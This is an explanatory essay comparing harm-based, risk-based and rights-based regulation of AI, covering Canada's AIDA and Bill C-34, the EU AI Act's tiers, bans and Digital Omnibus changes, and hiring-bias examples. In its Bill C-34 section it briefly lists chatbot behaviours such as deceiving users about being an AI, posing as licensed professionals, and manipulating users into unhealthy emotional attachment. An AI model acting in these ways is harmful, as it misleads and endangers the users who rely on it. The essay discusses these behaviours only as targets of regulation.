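Scassa's reading fits the clauses that companies would have dealt with day to day, nearly all of which applied before anybody was hurt. AIDA was a mostly risk-based law, but its short list of harms limited every risk duty that depended on it. Under clause 8, a company had to look for risks of biased output and of the three listed harms, and could ignore other risks.

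### Harm to groups

All three harms on AIDA's list happen to individuals, and so does biased output. Scassa objects that this leaves out systemic discrimination and harm to communities. When people lose jobs because of a biased system, she argues, the damage to their community, including continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement, matters as much as the individual losses. Broader frameworks existed at the time. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government covered effects on communities, and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, covered effects on society and the environment.

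Scassa also points out that some bias is easier to see across a group than in any one person's case. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through a hiring program, which selects 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women for interviews.

- Women interviewed: 15% × 10,000 = 1,500
- Women interviewed at the men's rate: 20% × 10,000 = 2,000
- Women who lost an interview because of the gap: 500 of the 8,500 rejected, or about 6 percent

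With this many applicants, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Yet a rejected woman who knows only these figures can show just a 6 percent chance that she lost an interview because of the program. The program has clearly harmed women as a group, but the figures do not show which women it harmed.

Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor, and LEAF, a legal fund that campaigns for women's equality, similarly objected that AIDA's definitions focused on individuals. They wanted the law to recognise harm to groups as well.

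A defender of AIDA's definition could reply that "harm to society" is so vague that a minister could use it against almost any system, which would defeat the purpose of having a list. The objection to vague wording is fair, but a legislature can describe some group harms precisely. In 1978 American employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The women's rate in the example is three-quarters of the men's, so the program would fail this test. AIDA's critics had found a serious gap in its list, but Parliament could have filled much of it by adding more harms.

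Other collective harms are harder to put into a formula. A flood of fake news videos might damage an election without injuring any particular voter, and people disagree about whether there was any damage and how to measure it.

In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that replaced the missing definition of "high-impact" with seven classes of use. They covered:

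- employment decisions
- decisions about providing services to individuals
- biometric systems
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

The amendments to AIDA would have listed the uses it covered, so an employer could see that hiring software was included. But listing uses would not have widened the list of harms, which is what critics of the individual definition of harm wanted. The amendments would also have created separate duties for general-purpose AI. Scassa had already recommended that the government scrap AIDA and start again with a proper public consultation.

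Parliament never decided between these positions. A House of Commons committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024 but stalled on the privacy provisions and did not reach AIDA. The whole bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, ending the session.

### Canada's second list

On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, whose main part is a proposed Digital Safety Act. The text, in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), names seven kinds of harmful content:

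- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI fakes
- content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor
- content that induces a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
- content that incites violence
- terrorist or violent extremist content

Some of these definitions require a judgement about probability. Bullying content, for example, must be capable of causing serious harm to a child's health, and hateful content must be "likely to foment" detestation or vilification. The definitions of intimate images and child sexual abuse material depend much more on what the content shows. These are the only two kinds of content that a social media company must block in Canada, normally within 24 hours of finding it or of a user flagging it. The bill's strictest duty therefore applies to the content that is easiest to identify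 without predicting its effects.

The bill also covers AI chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy. It applies to services with many users, and cabinet can add smaller ones that pose a significant risk of harm. Operators of these services would have a "duty to act responsibly", which clause 48 defines as compliance with particular clauses and certain orders, so it is less open-ended than the duty of care in negligence.

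Under one of those clauses, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt somebody, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. An inspector could test this in a few minutes by sending the chatbot messages of this kind.

Operators must also take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate any of the seven kinds of content or engage in certain harmful behaviours:

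- deceiving users about being an AI system
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that users might rely on
- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may lead them to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or acts that could kill or seriously injure somebody

The bill's trigger is risk, so one bad conversation would not be enough to prove a violation. A regulator would have to decide whether the operator's measures were adequate. Under the bill, it must consider a social media company's size and resources when it judges this, but the bill lists no comparable factors for chatbots. Each operator must also submit a safety plan with its own assessment of the risks. Naming the harms shows companies what to look for, but leaves open how likely those harms are and how much prevention is enough.

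That regulator would be a new Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. It could inspect companies, order them to comply and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A court could fine a company that disobeyed an order up to C$20 million or 5 percent of revenue, whichever is greater.

Like AIDA, the bill postpones many decisions. The Ottawa law professor Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, supports the duty to act responsibly but counts 50 key decisions left for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, including which platforms the law covers and what they must do about harmful content. In the October debate, one MP defended the gaps by claiming that a bill covering every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, calls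 implausible. Still, no statute can list every safety measure for every platform, but Parliament could at least settle which platforms the law covers.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. MediaPolicy.ca reports that the House of Commons heritage committee has one day of public testimony left and will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that culture minister Marc Miller has said he is open to "reasonable" ones.

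The fiercest arguments are about the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hatred. Conservatives want to replace that definition with the stricter "intense and extreme" standard from criminal law. The government answers that nobody can be imprisoned under the bill and that platforms don't have to remove hate speech. Critics fear that the threat of large penalties will make platforms remove too much anyway. Listing hatred as a harm has not settled what it means, but MPs are debating the definition in public before the law takes effect, as supporters of lists think they should.

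### Banning a practice by name

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some types of AI system outright, which neither Canadian bill does. The article's original eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. Another forbids the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A violation can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

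An employer that uses software to read its staff's moods from their faces breaks the law even if the software is accurate and nobody has complained. No official has to estimate the risk in that office, because legislators have already judged the practice too dangerous in general. But the ban also stops harmless uses, and an employer can't escape it by proving that its system is safe.

Parts of Article 5 still require judgments about probability. It prohibits manipulative AI techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. When deciding whether to use it, they must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm that would occur without it.

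The newest ban is closer to the ideal. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Canada's Bill C-34 would make social media companies block such images once they appear. Blocking can limit the damage to the victim, but by then other people may already have seen and copied the image. The EU's approach can prevent the image from being made at all, if regulators can find the app's maker and enforce the ban.

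### When nobody has listed the harm

The most serious objection to lists is that they go out of date, as the nudification ban shows. The app DeepNude was already undressing women in photographs in June 2019, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act adopted in 2024 required labels on deepfakes but did not ban such apps. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Legislators then added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, an amending law already under negotiation, and the ban applied within a year of the scandal. But by then the problem had been public for more than seven years, and the delay would probably have been longer without a suitable bill in progress.

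Canada was slow for a different reason. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* points out that Bill C-34 lists the same seven kinds of content as Bill C-63, which the government introduced in February 2024 and which never became law. The 14-year-old in the *Garcia* case died that same month after using a chatbot. Bill C-63 named content that induces children to harm themselves, but its duties applied to social media and not to chatbots. A legislature can list the right harm and still fail to cover it by leaving out the services where it occurs. The government proposed covering chatbots more than two years after it introduced Bill C-63, and that proposal is still only a bill.

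Some lists are easier to extend than others:

| List | Who can extend it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA's kinds of harm | Parliament | Never extended before the bill lapsed |
| Bill C-34's kinds of harmful content | Parliament | Same seven as in 2024 |
| Bill C-34's harmful chatbot behaviours | Digital Safety Commission, after public comment | Not yet in force |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | EU legislators | Extended once, about two years after the Act took effect |

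Letting the Digital Safety Commission add harmful chatbot behaviours to the list should be much faster than waiting for Parliament. However, it weakens some of the advantages of a list, since companies can't be sure what the Commission will add next and elected politicians don't vote on the additions. Bill C-34 makes a sensible compromise by letting only Parliament extend the list that affects what people may say to each other online, while allowing the regulator to respond quickly to new chatbot behaviour.

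The bill would also help officials notice harms that are missing from its lists. Chatbot companies would have to summarise any research they have done on other content, behaviour or design features that pose a risk of significant psychological or physical harm. This is a good idea, but a company that does no research would have nothing to report. Ramakrishnan's worry about liability applies here too, since a company may avoid studies that could lead to new rules.

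Legislators can sometimes act faster by listing what a law covers than by waiting for a risk assessment. Collins (2026) reports in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* that Miller is considering an amendment to bring these platforms into the bill, and that he told the committee the industry is less studied than social media. Cabinet could probably add the platforms later without an amendment, but only after the Commission had analysed them and found a significant risk of harm to children. With so little research, that could take years. Parliament could name them in the Act now, but it would have to do so without that evidence.

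## The case for controlling risk before harm

If lawmakers wait for good evidence about a new technology, people often get hurt first. Supporters of risk regulation want companies to look for dangers and reduce them before release, and they want officials to be able to step in without waiting for a victim to sue.

The case for controlling risk before harm starts from features of AI harms that make lawsuits difficult. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the law professor Margot Kaminski writes that these harms are often systemic and large in scale, that their causes are hard to prove in court, and that some are still only risks of future harm. She sees why risk regulation looks like a good fit, but criticises it for assuming that society should use the technology in the first place.

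The hiring program shows how scale and proof are connected. Suppose 100 employers use it, and each gets applications from 200 men and 200 equally qualified women. As before, the program selects 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women for interviews.

- Interviews that women lose at each employer: 5% × 200 = 10
- Interviews that women lose in total: 10 × 100 = 1,000

Each employer sees the program select about 40 men and 30 women. A fair program would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in five, so an employer that checked its own figures could easily conclude that nothing was wrong, and a rejected applicant knows even less. But the developer could combine the figures from all 100 employers, and the gap would be much too large to blame on chance. The developer could also have found the problem before selling the program, by entering each test application twice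 and changing only the details that reveal the applicant's sex.

The harm is systemic because the same flaw is present wherever the program is used. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one company, who can try elsewhere, but a woman who applies to several companies that use the program may lose out at each for the same reason.

Courts may also turn away people who face only a risk of harm. TransUnion, an American credit agency, used software that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly flagged thousands as potential matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages because the company had not sent their reports to anyone. A regulator with the power to act on risk could have made TransUnion compare birth dates as well as names while the false flags were still in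 its files.

A regulator may still fail to find the dangers in time. The law professors De Gregorio and Ruschemeier, in *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness*, call the harms of AI "notoriously difficult to prove or prevent", and harms that are hard to prevent are a problem for risk regulation too. The argument for acting early is strongest for dangers like the hiring program's bias, which a developer can test for cheaply and victims can hardly detect. It is weaker when nobody knows what to test for.

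### How product safety law works

Product safety law has dealt with dangers in advance for decades. Take a manufacturer that plans to sell a light-up toy with a button battery inside:

1. **Identify the hazards.** A small child could swallow the battery, which can cause severe burns in the throat within two hours.
2. **Estimate the risk.** The manufacturer considers how many toddlers will play with the toy, how easily the battery compartment breaks open, and how bad the injuries would be.
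3. **Reduce the risk.** The best solution is a toy that needs no button battery. The next best is a compartment that only a screwdriver can open. A warning label comes last, because parents may not read it and toddlers can't.
4. **Check conformity.** The manufacturer tests the toy against a technical standard, for example by dropping it to see whether the compartment stays shut. For some products the law requires an independent body to do the checking.
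5. **Watch the market.** The manufacturer follows up complaints and accidents, while officials buy toys in shops and test them.
6. **Recall the product.** If the toy turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer or the authorities stop sales and get it back from customers.

The last two steps often depend on reports of injuries, so even this method is partly a response to harm. But it allows action after the first few injuries, or after a near miss, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

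In the EU, legislators usually write broad safety requirements and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A law on toy safety, for example, does not specify the height of a drop test. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can prove safety in other ways, but this is usually more work.

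### The American test of unreasonable risk

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does similar work in the United States. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the agency can impose a safety standard when reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce "an unreasonable risk of injury". It can ban a product if no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. It can do either without an injured claimant or proof that a manufacturer was careless.

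In the late 1970s, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that the blades of walk-behind lawn mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year. The agency required blades to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. Manufacturers challenged the standard, but in *Southland Mower v. CPSC* (1980) a federal appeals court upheld most of it. The court said a risk is unreasonable if the severity of the injury, combined with its likelihood, outweighs the burden that the rule places on manufacturers and consumers. This test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, except that an agency applies it to a whole industry in advance.

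The CPSC did worse three years later, when it defended a ban on a type of foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. In *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983), the same court struck down the ban, partly because the agency's estimate of the cancer risk relied too heavily on a single study of rats. The mower rule was much easier to defend because the agency had hospital reports of many past injuries, though it didn't need to bring a victim to court. A regulator that wanted to restrict a new AI system would often have to rely on predictions of harm, as the CPSC did with the foam.

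The American statute would not apply to the hiring program, because it covers only death, injury and illness from consumer products. The EU has done something much more ambitious by extending the product safety method to discrimination and other violations of rights.

### The tiers of the AI Act

Teichmann explains in *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act combines precaution with proportionality and sorts uses of AI into four tiers.

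| Tier | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Reading employees' emotions at work | Ban |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants | Duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | Customer service chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filter | Almost no duties |

General-purpose models have their own rules, which are stricter for models with systemic risk.

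The European Commission's *Article 6* lists two ways a system can enter the high-risk tier. One is through existing product law. For example, AI that serves as a safety component of a lift is high-risk if the law on lifts requires an outside body to assess the lift. The same applies to AI that is itself a product requiring outside assessment, such as some medical software. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), this route is meant to exclude low-risk AI features in the same products.

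The other way is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

As with the bans, legislators have already assessed the risks of these uses. The Commission can amend the list unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

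A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, search for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a human assessment. But according to the version of the article on activeMind.legal, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

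The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before launch, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, simplified the registration but kept all three requirements. Without these duties, authorities could not easily find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

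### One hiring program, step by step

Suppose a small software company develops the hiring program and sells it to employers. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

The program is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The exemption does not apply because using personal data to predict how well people will work is profiling. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could probably qualify.

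The provider's central duty is to run a risk management system throughout the program's life. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, it must:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use
- estimate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after sale
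- adopt measures against the risks it has identified

For the hiring program, the provider should discover in testing that women get lower scores. It should also foresee that some employers will reject everybody below a certain score without reading the applications. As with the toy, the provider has to try changing the design first. It could retrain the program on better data or stop it from penalising career breaks. It could then add a step that asks a recruiter to confirm each rejection. Finally, it has to warn employers about the remaining dangers. Under Recital 65 of the Act, the instructions should cover foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks to people's rights.

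The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the new version selects 18 percent of women and still 20 percent of men. The 20,000 women who apply to the 100 employers would get 400 fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate, compared with 1,000 fewer before. The program would pass the American four-fifths rule, since the women's rate is nine-tenths of the men's. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether this is good enough.

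Before selling the program, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the program against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The provider can do this itself. According to the European Union's recitals to the Omnibus, outside assessors currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. So the company that decided the remaining bias was acceptable also certifies that this decision meets the law. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the program and registers it. Self-assessment is the weakest point in the procedure, although it is also common for ordinary products.

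Employers must also follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are using it. Public employers, unlike most private ones, must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Rejected applicants have some rights to complain and to ask for an explanation.

Once the program is in use, the provider must collect data on how it performs. If the provider learns that the program has probably caused a serious incident, which can include a breach of the law against discrimination, it normally has 15 days to notify the authorities. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a program that breaks the Act's rules. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative and order the same measures, without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. They can also require changes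 to a program that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights.

### Is the Act really risk-based?

The best-known critique of this system, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), comes from a supporter of risk regulation. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that the AI Act uses the language of risk without following the method. He discloses that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research. This support is relevant, but his objections still have to be answered.

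He objects to the fixed categories. In his view, a risk-based law would assess the danger of a particular system in a particular setting, whereas Annex III classifies typical cases in advance. A tool that finds duplicate files may fall under the list simply because an employer or a court uses it, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for the exemption. Meanwhile, health software that doesn't count as a medical device may face few duties even if it puts patients at risk. In *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, Gikay (2024) similarly criticizes what he calls "compartmentalized" risk classification. He thinks the EU chose it largely to stay consistent with its product safety laws, and recommends that the UK assess risks in context instead.

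Ebers also complains that the AI Act doesn't weigh benefits. The EU's rules on medical devices allow a manufacturer to accept a risk if the benefits to patients outweigh it, and the CPSC has to consider what consumers lose when it restricts a product. The Act has no general test of this kind. Suppose an opaque program detects 95 of 100 tumours, while one that can explain its results detects 85. According to Ebers, the Act doesn't make clear whether a provider may defend the opaque program on the grounds that it detects ten more tumours.

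His third complaint is that the risk tiers lack a firm basis in evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations when it designed them, although it admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and member states then added further uses with little explanation. The Act lists criteria for future changes to Annex III, but Ebers finds no account of how anyone applied them to the original list. He concludes that the categories are largely a political compromise.

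Defenders of fixed categories can reply that these let companies know in advance which rules apply, as a list of harms would. A start-up can look up hiring software in Annex III in a few minutes. If the law instead required a fresh assessment of every system, the start-up would have to produce one without knowing whether the authorities would agree with it. Large companies could do this more easily. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor and critic of the Act, similarly argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that uncertain rules tend to favour "those with enough lawyers, money and time".

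The exemption makes the Act less predictable than this reply implies, because a provider still has to decide what counts as a narrow task. But it also partly answers Ebers's objection. The maker of the duplicate-finding tool has to write a short assessment and fill in a form, which is a small burden in exchange for a list that most companies can understand. The reply does not address the problem of patients whose health software is missing from the list.

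Defenders argue that financial benefits should not justify discrimination. Suppose the original hiring program saves each of the 100 employers 20,000 euros a year, or 2 million euros in total, and an official values a lost interview at 1,500 euros. The 1,000 interviews that women lose are worth 1.5 million euros, so the program passes a simple cost-benefit test, yet the women receive none of the savings. EU equality law lets employers justify some practices that disadvantage women, but only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, and saving money is usually not enough.

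This reply works for hiring but not for the tumour program, where the same patients bear the risk and receive the benefit. Ebers is right that the Act should allow a provider to make that argument. His case is weaker for most of Annex III. He also doubts that a risk-based law is suitable for protecting fundamental rights, because conduct either violates a right or doesn't.

Defenders have the least to say about evidence. They can point out that evidence is scarce partly because harms such as biased hiring are hard to notice, and that waiting for proof would bring back the problem risk regulation is supposed to solve. There were also some warning signs before the Commission made its proposal. Amazon, for instance, had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Still, a few known failures don't show that the eight areas are the right ones.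 Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this by using its existing powers to amend Annex III and issue guidelines, provided it collects better evidence and weighs benefits separately. That plan is reasonable, but it requires experience with the rules, which is still almost entirely lacking.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules for hiring software were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

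| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, until October 2026. The others are still in development, so the provider of the hiring program cannot yet look up how to test for bias or how much bias is too much.

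Missing standards only partly explain the delay. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers it a more substantial cause that many member states had not fully set up the national authorities needed to enforce the Act. She points out that standards are voluntary and that the Act could legally apply without them, but it could not work without these authorities. The Omnibus itself mentions both problems.

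*The AI Omnibus*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls the changes deregulation and objects that the EU reopened the law before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. Raposo instead thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the delay only gives companies more time to remain uncertain about them. She also doubts that there will be enough qualified outside assessors for the products that need them. Both are right that the delay alone solves nothing, but applying the rules on time without standards or enforcers would not have protected many job applicants either.

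The Omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves:

- AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028.
- Developers and users of AI have more freedom to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
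- The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding one.

The rule on sensitive data should help with hiring software, since a company can't easily test for racial bias without knowing applicants' race. The narrower definition of a safety component also ties the product rules more closely to actual danger, as Ebers would want.

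The exemption for older systems may matter more than any of these changes. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the provider launches its hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. A program meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make a program fairer. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change.

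As of December 2026, no provider of hiring software has had to follow Article 9. The EU's bans already apply, but they show little about whether risk management works. Neither critics nor supporters can yet cite evidence from the high-risk rules, such as useless assessments or biased programs kept off the market. Useful results are unlikely before 2029, because providers will need time to comply and researchers to collect data.

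Researchers could eventually use the exemption for older programs to test whether newer ones, which must follow the rules, treat applicants more fairly. The comparison would be imperfect, since newer programs may be better anyway and companies with something to hide may hurry to launch before the deadline. The older programs also won't have to appear in the EU database, so researchers will first have to find out which employers are using them.

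## The case that risk language hides rights and political choices

The maker of a hiring program can decide for itself that the program's remaining bias is acceptable. It records this decision in a technical file that rejected applicants will probably never see. Some critics think this is a political decision about who should bear the harms of AI, and that calling it risk management makes it look like an engineering decision.

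Kaminski's 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* develops this criticism most fully. She also applies it to her own earlier work, because she had called for risk regulation of AI without considering what comes with it.

### What comes with the word "risk"

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors treated her death as a harm that one person had caused and charged the car's backup driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Safety investigators looked at the whole system instead. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, although people tend to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which in Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20.

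Kaminski thinks the investigators' view is often more accurate, and it is certainly more useful for preventing the next crash. Her first objection, though, is that officials who ask how to make self-driving cars safe enough have already accepted that the cars will be on the road and that some people will die. She uses the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for laws that are meant to fix a technology so that people can use it, and that rarely address whether they should use it at all.

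One of Kaminski's examples is NarxCare, a program that American doctors and pharmacists use to identify patients who may be misusing opioids. It can wrongly flag cancer patients, who often see several specialists, as people shopping around for drugs. She cites research that found no evidence that the monitoring programs NarxCare serves reduce overdose deaths. Critics still mostly suggest improving such tools, and few seriously propose ending them.

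Her second objection is that risk assessment favours harms that people can count. Identity theft causes a financial loss, but nobody knows how to measure the loss of dignity or autonomy when a company watches its workers all day. Averages can also hide people who differ from them, and regulators have often based their averages on adult white men.

Third, a number can disguise a policy choice. When assessing carcinogens in food, American regulators used a conversion factor of 100 to apply the results of animal studies to humans. The figure looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this kind of disguise the "science charade".

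The same thing could happen with the hiring program. Suppose a technical standard says how close the women's interview rate must be to the men's, which is 20 percent. For every 10,000 women who apply:

- If the minimum is 80 percent of the men's rate, women can lose up to 400 interviews.
- If the minimum is 95 percent, they can lose up to 100.

Statistics can show how much women would lose under each limit, but not which limit is fair. In the EU, private standards bodies may end up making much of that choice.

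Finally, Kaminski objects that risk regulation usually leaves injured people without compensation. It can even block compensation they could otherwise seek. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter prevented an injured patient from suing its manufacturer under state law. When people can't sue, regulators also lose the information that lawsuits provide about how products fail.

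The first objection applies mainly to light regulation. American law keeps new medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until regulators find them safe enough, and Kaminski counts both systems as risk regulation. A risk-based law can also ban a use of AI outright, as the EU's does with reading employees' emotions.

Her other objections apply more widely. The food regulators worked for the public and had real power, yet they still built a policy choice into a number. Strict regulation can also make the compensation problem worse. The claims in *Riegel* failed because the device had gone through the most demanding approval process, while patients injured by devices that had lighter review could often still sue. Legislators can prevent this by stating that approval doesn't block lawsuits.

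### Four models of risk regulation

Kaminski argues that people often disagree about risk regulation because they have different models in mind.

| Model | Origin | How it works | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Officials measure harms and weigh costs against benefits | An agency, which must defend its figures |
| Democratic oversight | US environmental law | An agency publishes an assessment before a project begins | The public |
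| Allocation of regulators' effort | Britain's Hampton Report, 2005 | Officials rank activities by risk and concentrate on the most dangerous | The regulator |
| Enterprise risk management | Company practice | Staff keep looking for risks and reducing them | Mostly the company itself |

Under the first model, an agency might put a price on each interview women lose and compare the total with the employers' savings. Under the second, women's groups could read the assessment and object before the program launches. But American environmental law mainly requires disclosure, so an agency may still approve a dam after properly describing the damage the dam will do. A similar law on AI could embarrass the maker of a biased program without preventing the program's use.

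Under the third model, the regulator would rank hiring software as high-risk and inspect its makers more often than the makers of spam filters. Kaminski traces the AI Act to this model and to product safety law. Under the fourth model, which NIST's AI risk framework follows, the maker's own staff would keep testing the software. This suits software that changes every month, but outsiders might never learn the results.

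The second and fourth models conflict. Companies say that if they have to publish their assessments, employees will be less willing to write down problems. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US bill that did not pass, offered a compromise. Companies would have kept their full assessments private, and the FTC would have published an annual report and a database with extracts from their summaries.

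An impact assessment can serve any of these purposes except the first, so a campaigner and a company lawyer may both support impact assessments but strongly object to each other's version. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks for the public's benefit unless someone outside checks their work. She suggests keeping risk regulation but using more of its tools, such as licences with conditions and thresholds for shutting a system down, and adding individual rights and liability. She was writing about a draft of the AI Act. The final version added some individual rights, but not a right to compensation.

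### Wrongs that do not depend on probability

Two months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the campaign group Access Now urged it to base the law on rights rather than risks. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) wanted a law modelled on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and objected to replacing people's rights with a risk exercise run by companies that had an interest in selling the technology. Leufer later argued in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the final Act's move away from the GDPR's approach had weakened its protection of human rights.

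The objection is easiest to see with surveillance. Suppose the police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station to find 10 wanted people. The software finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 other people.

- Wanted people found: 8
- Innocent people flagged: about 100
- Innocent people scanned: 99,990

A risk assessor might focus on the 100 false alarms, and would probably report a great improvement if better software cut them to 10. A rights lawyer would start with the 99,990 people whose faces the police scanned without any reason to suspect them. The intrusion is certain for each of them, and better accuracy does not reduce it. If the scanning is unlawful, it wrongs all of them, however many criminals the police catch.

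This reasoning leads campaigners to ask for bans. A civil society declaration published by Amnesty International (2021) called for bans on emotion recognition and some kinds of biometric sorting. It also objected to broad exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, because they would undermine the necessity and proportionality requirements of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

But proportionality involves weighing too. Under the Charter, a government can limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In the railway station example, a court would ask how many wanted people the police were likely to find and whether they could find them another way. Unlike a cost-benefit test, proportionality requires the government to justify the intrusion, and small benefits to many people can't simply add up to a justification. The claim that nobody may ever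 balance rights against benefits is too strong for privacy and some kinds of discrimination, though a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no weighing at all.

A court can find that somebody has violated a right without relying on statistics. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice found direct discrimination by Feryn, a Belgian door company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters. No rejected applicant had come forward. But the court relied partly on its judgement that such a statement was likely to discourage people from applying.

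The hiring program's bias isn't stated anywhere, so an investigator can find it only by comparing groups. A regulator with 20 inspectors also has to guess which companies to investigate first. Both tasks require estimates of who is likely to be affected. Those estimates help officials find violations and set priorities, but officials needn't use them to decide whether a violation is acceptable.

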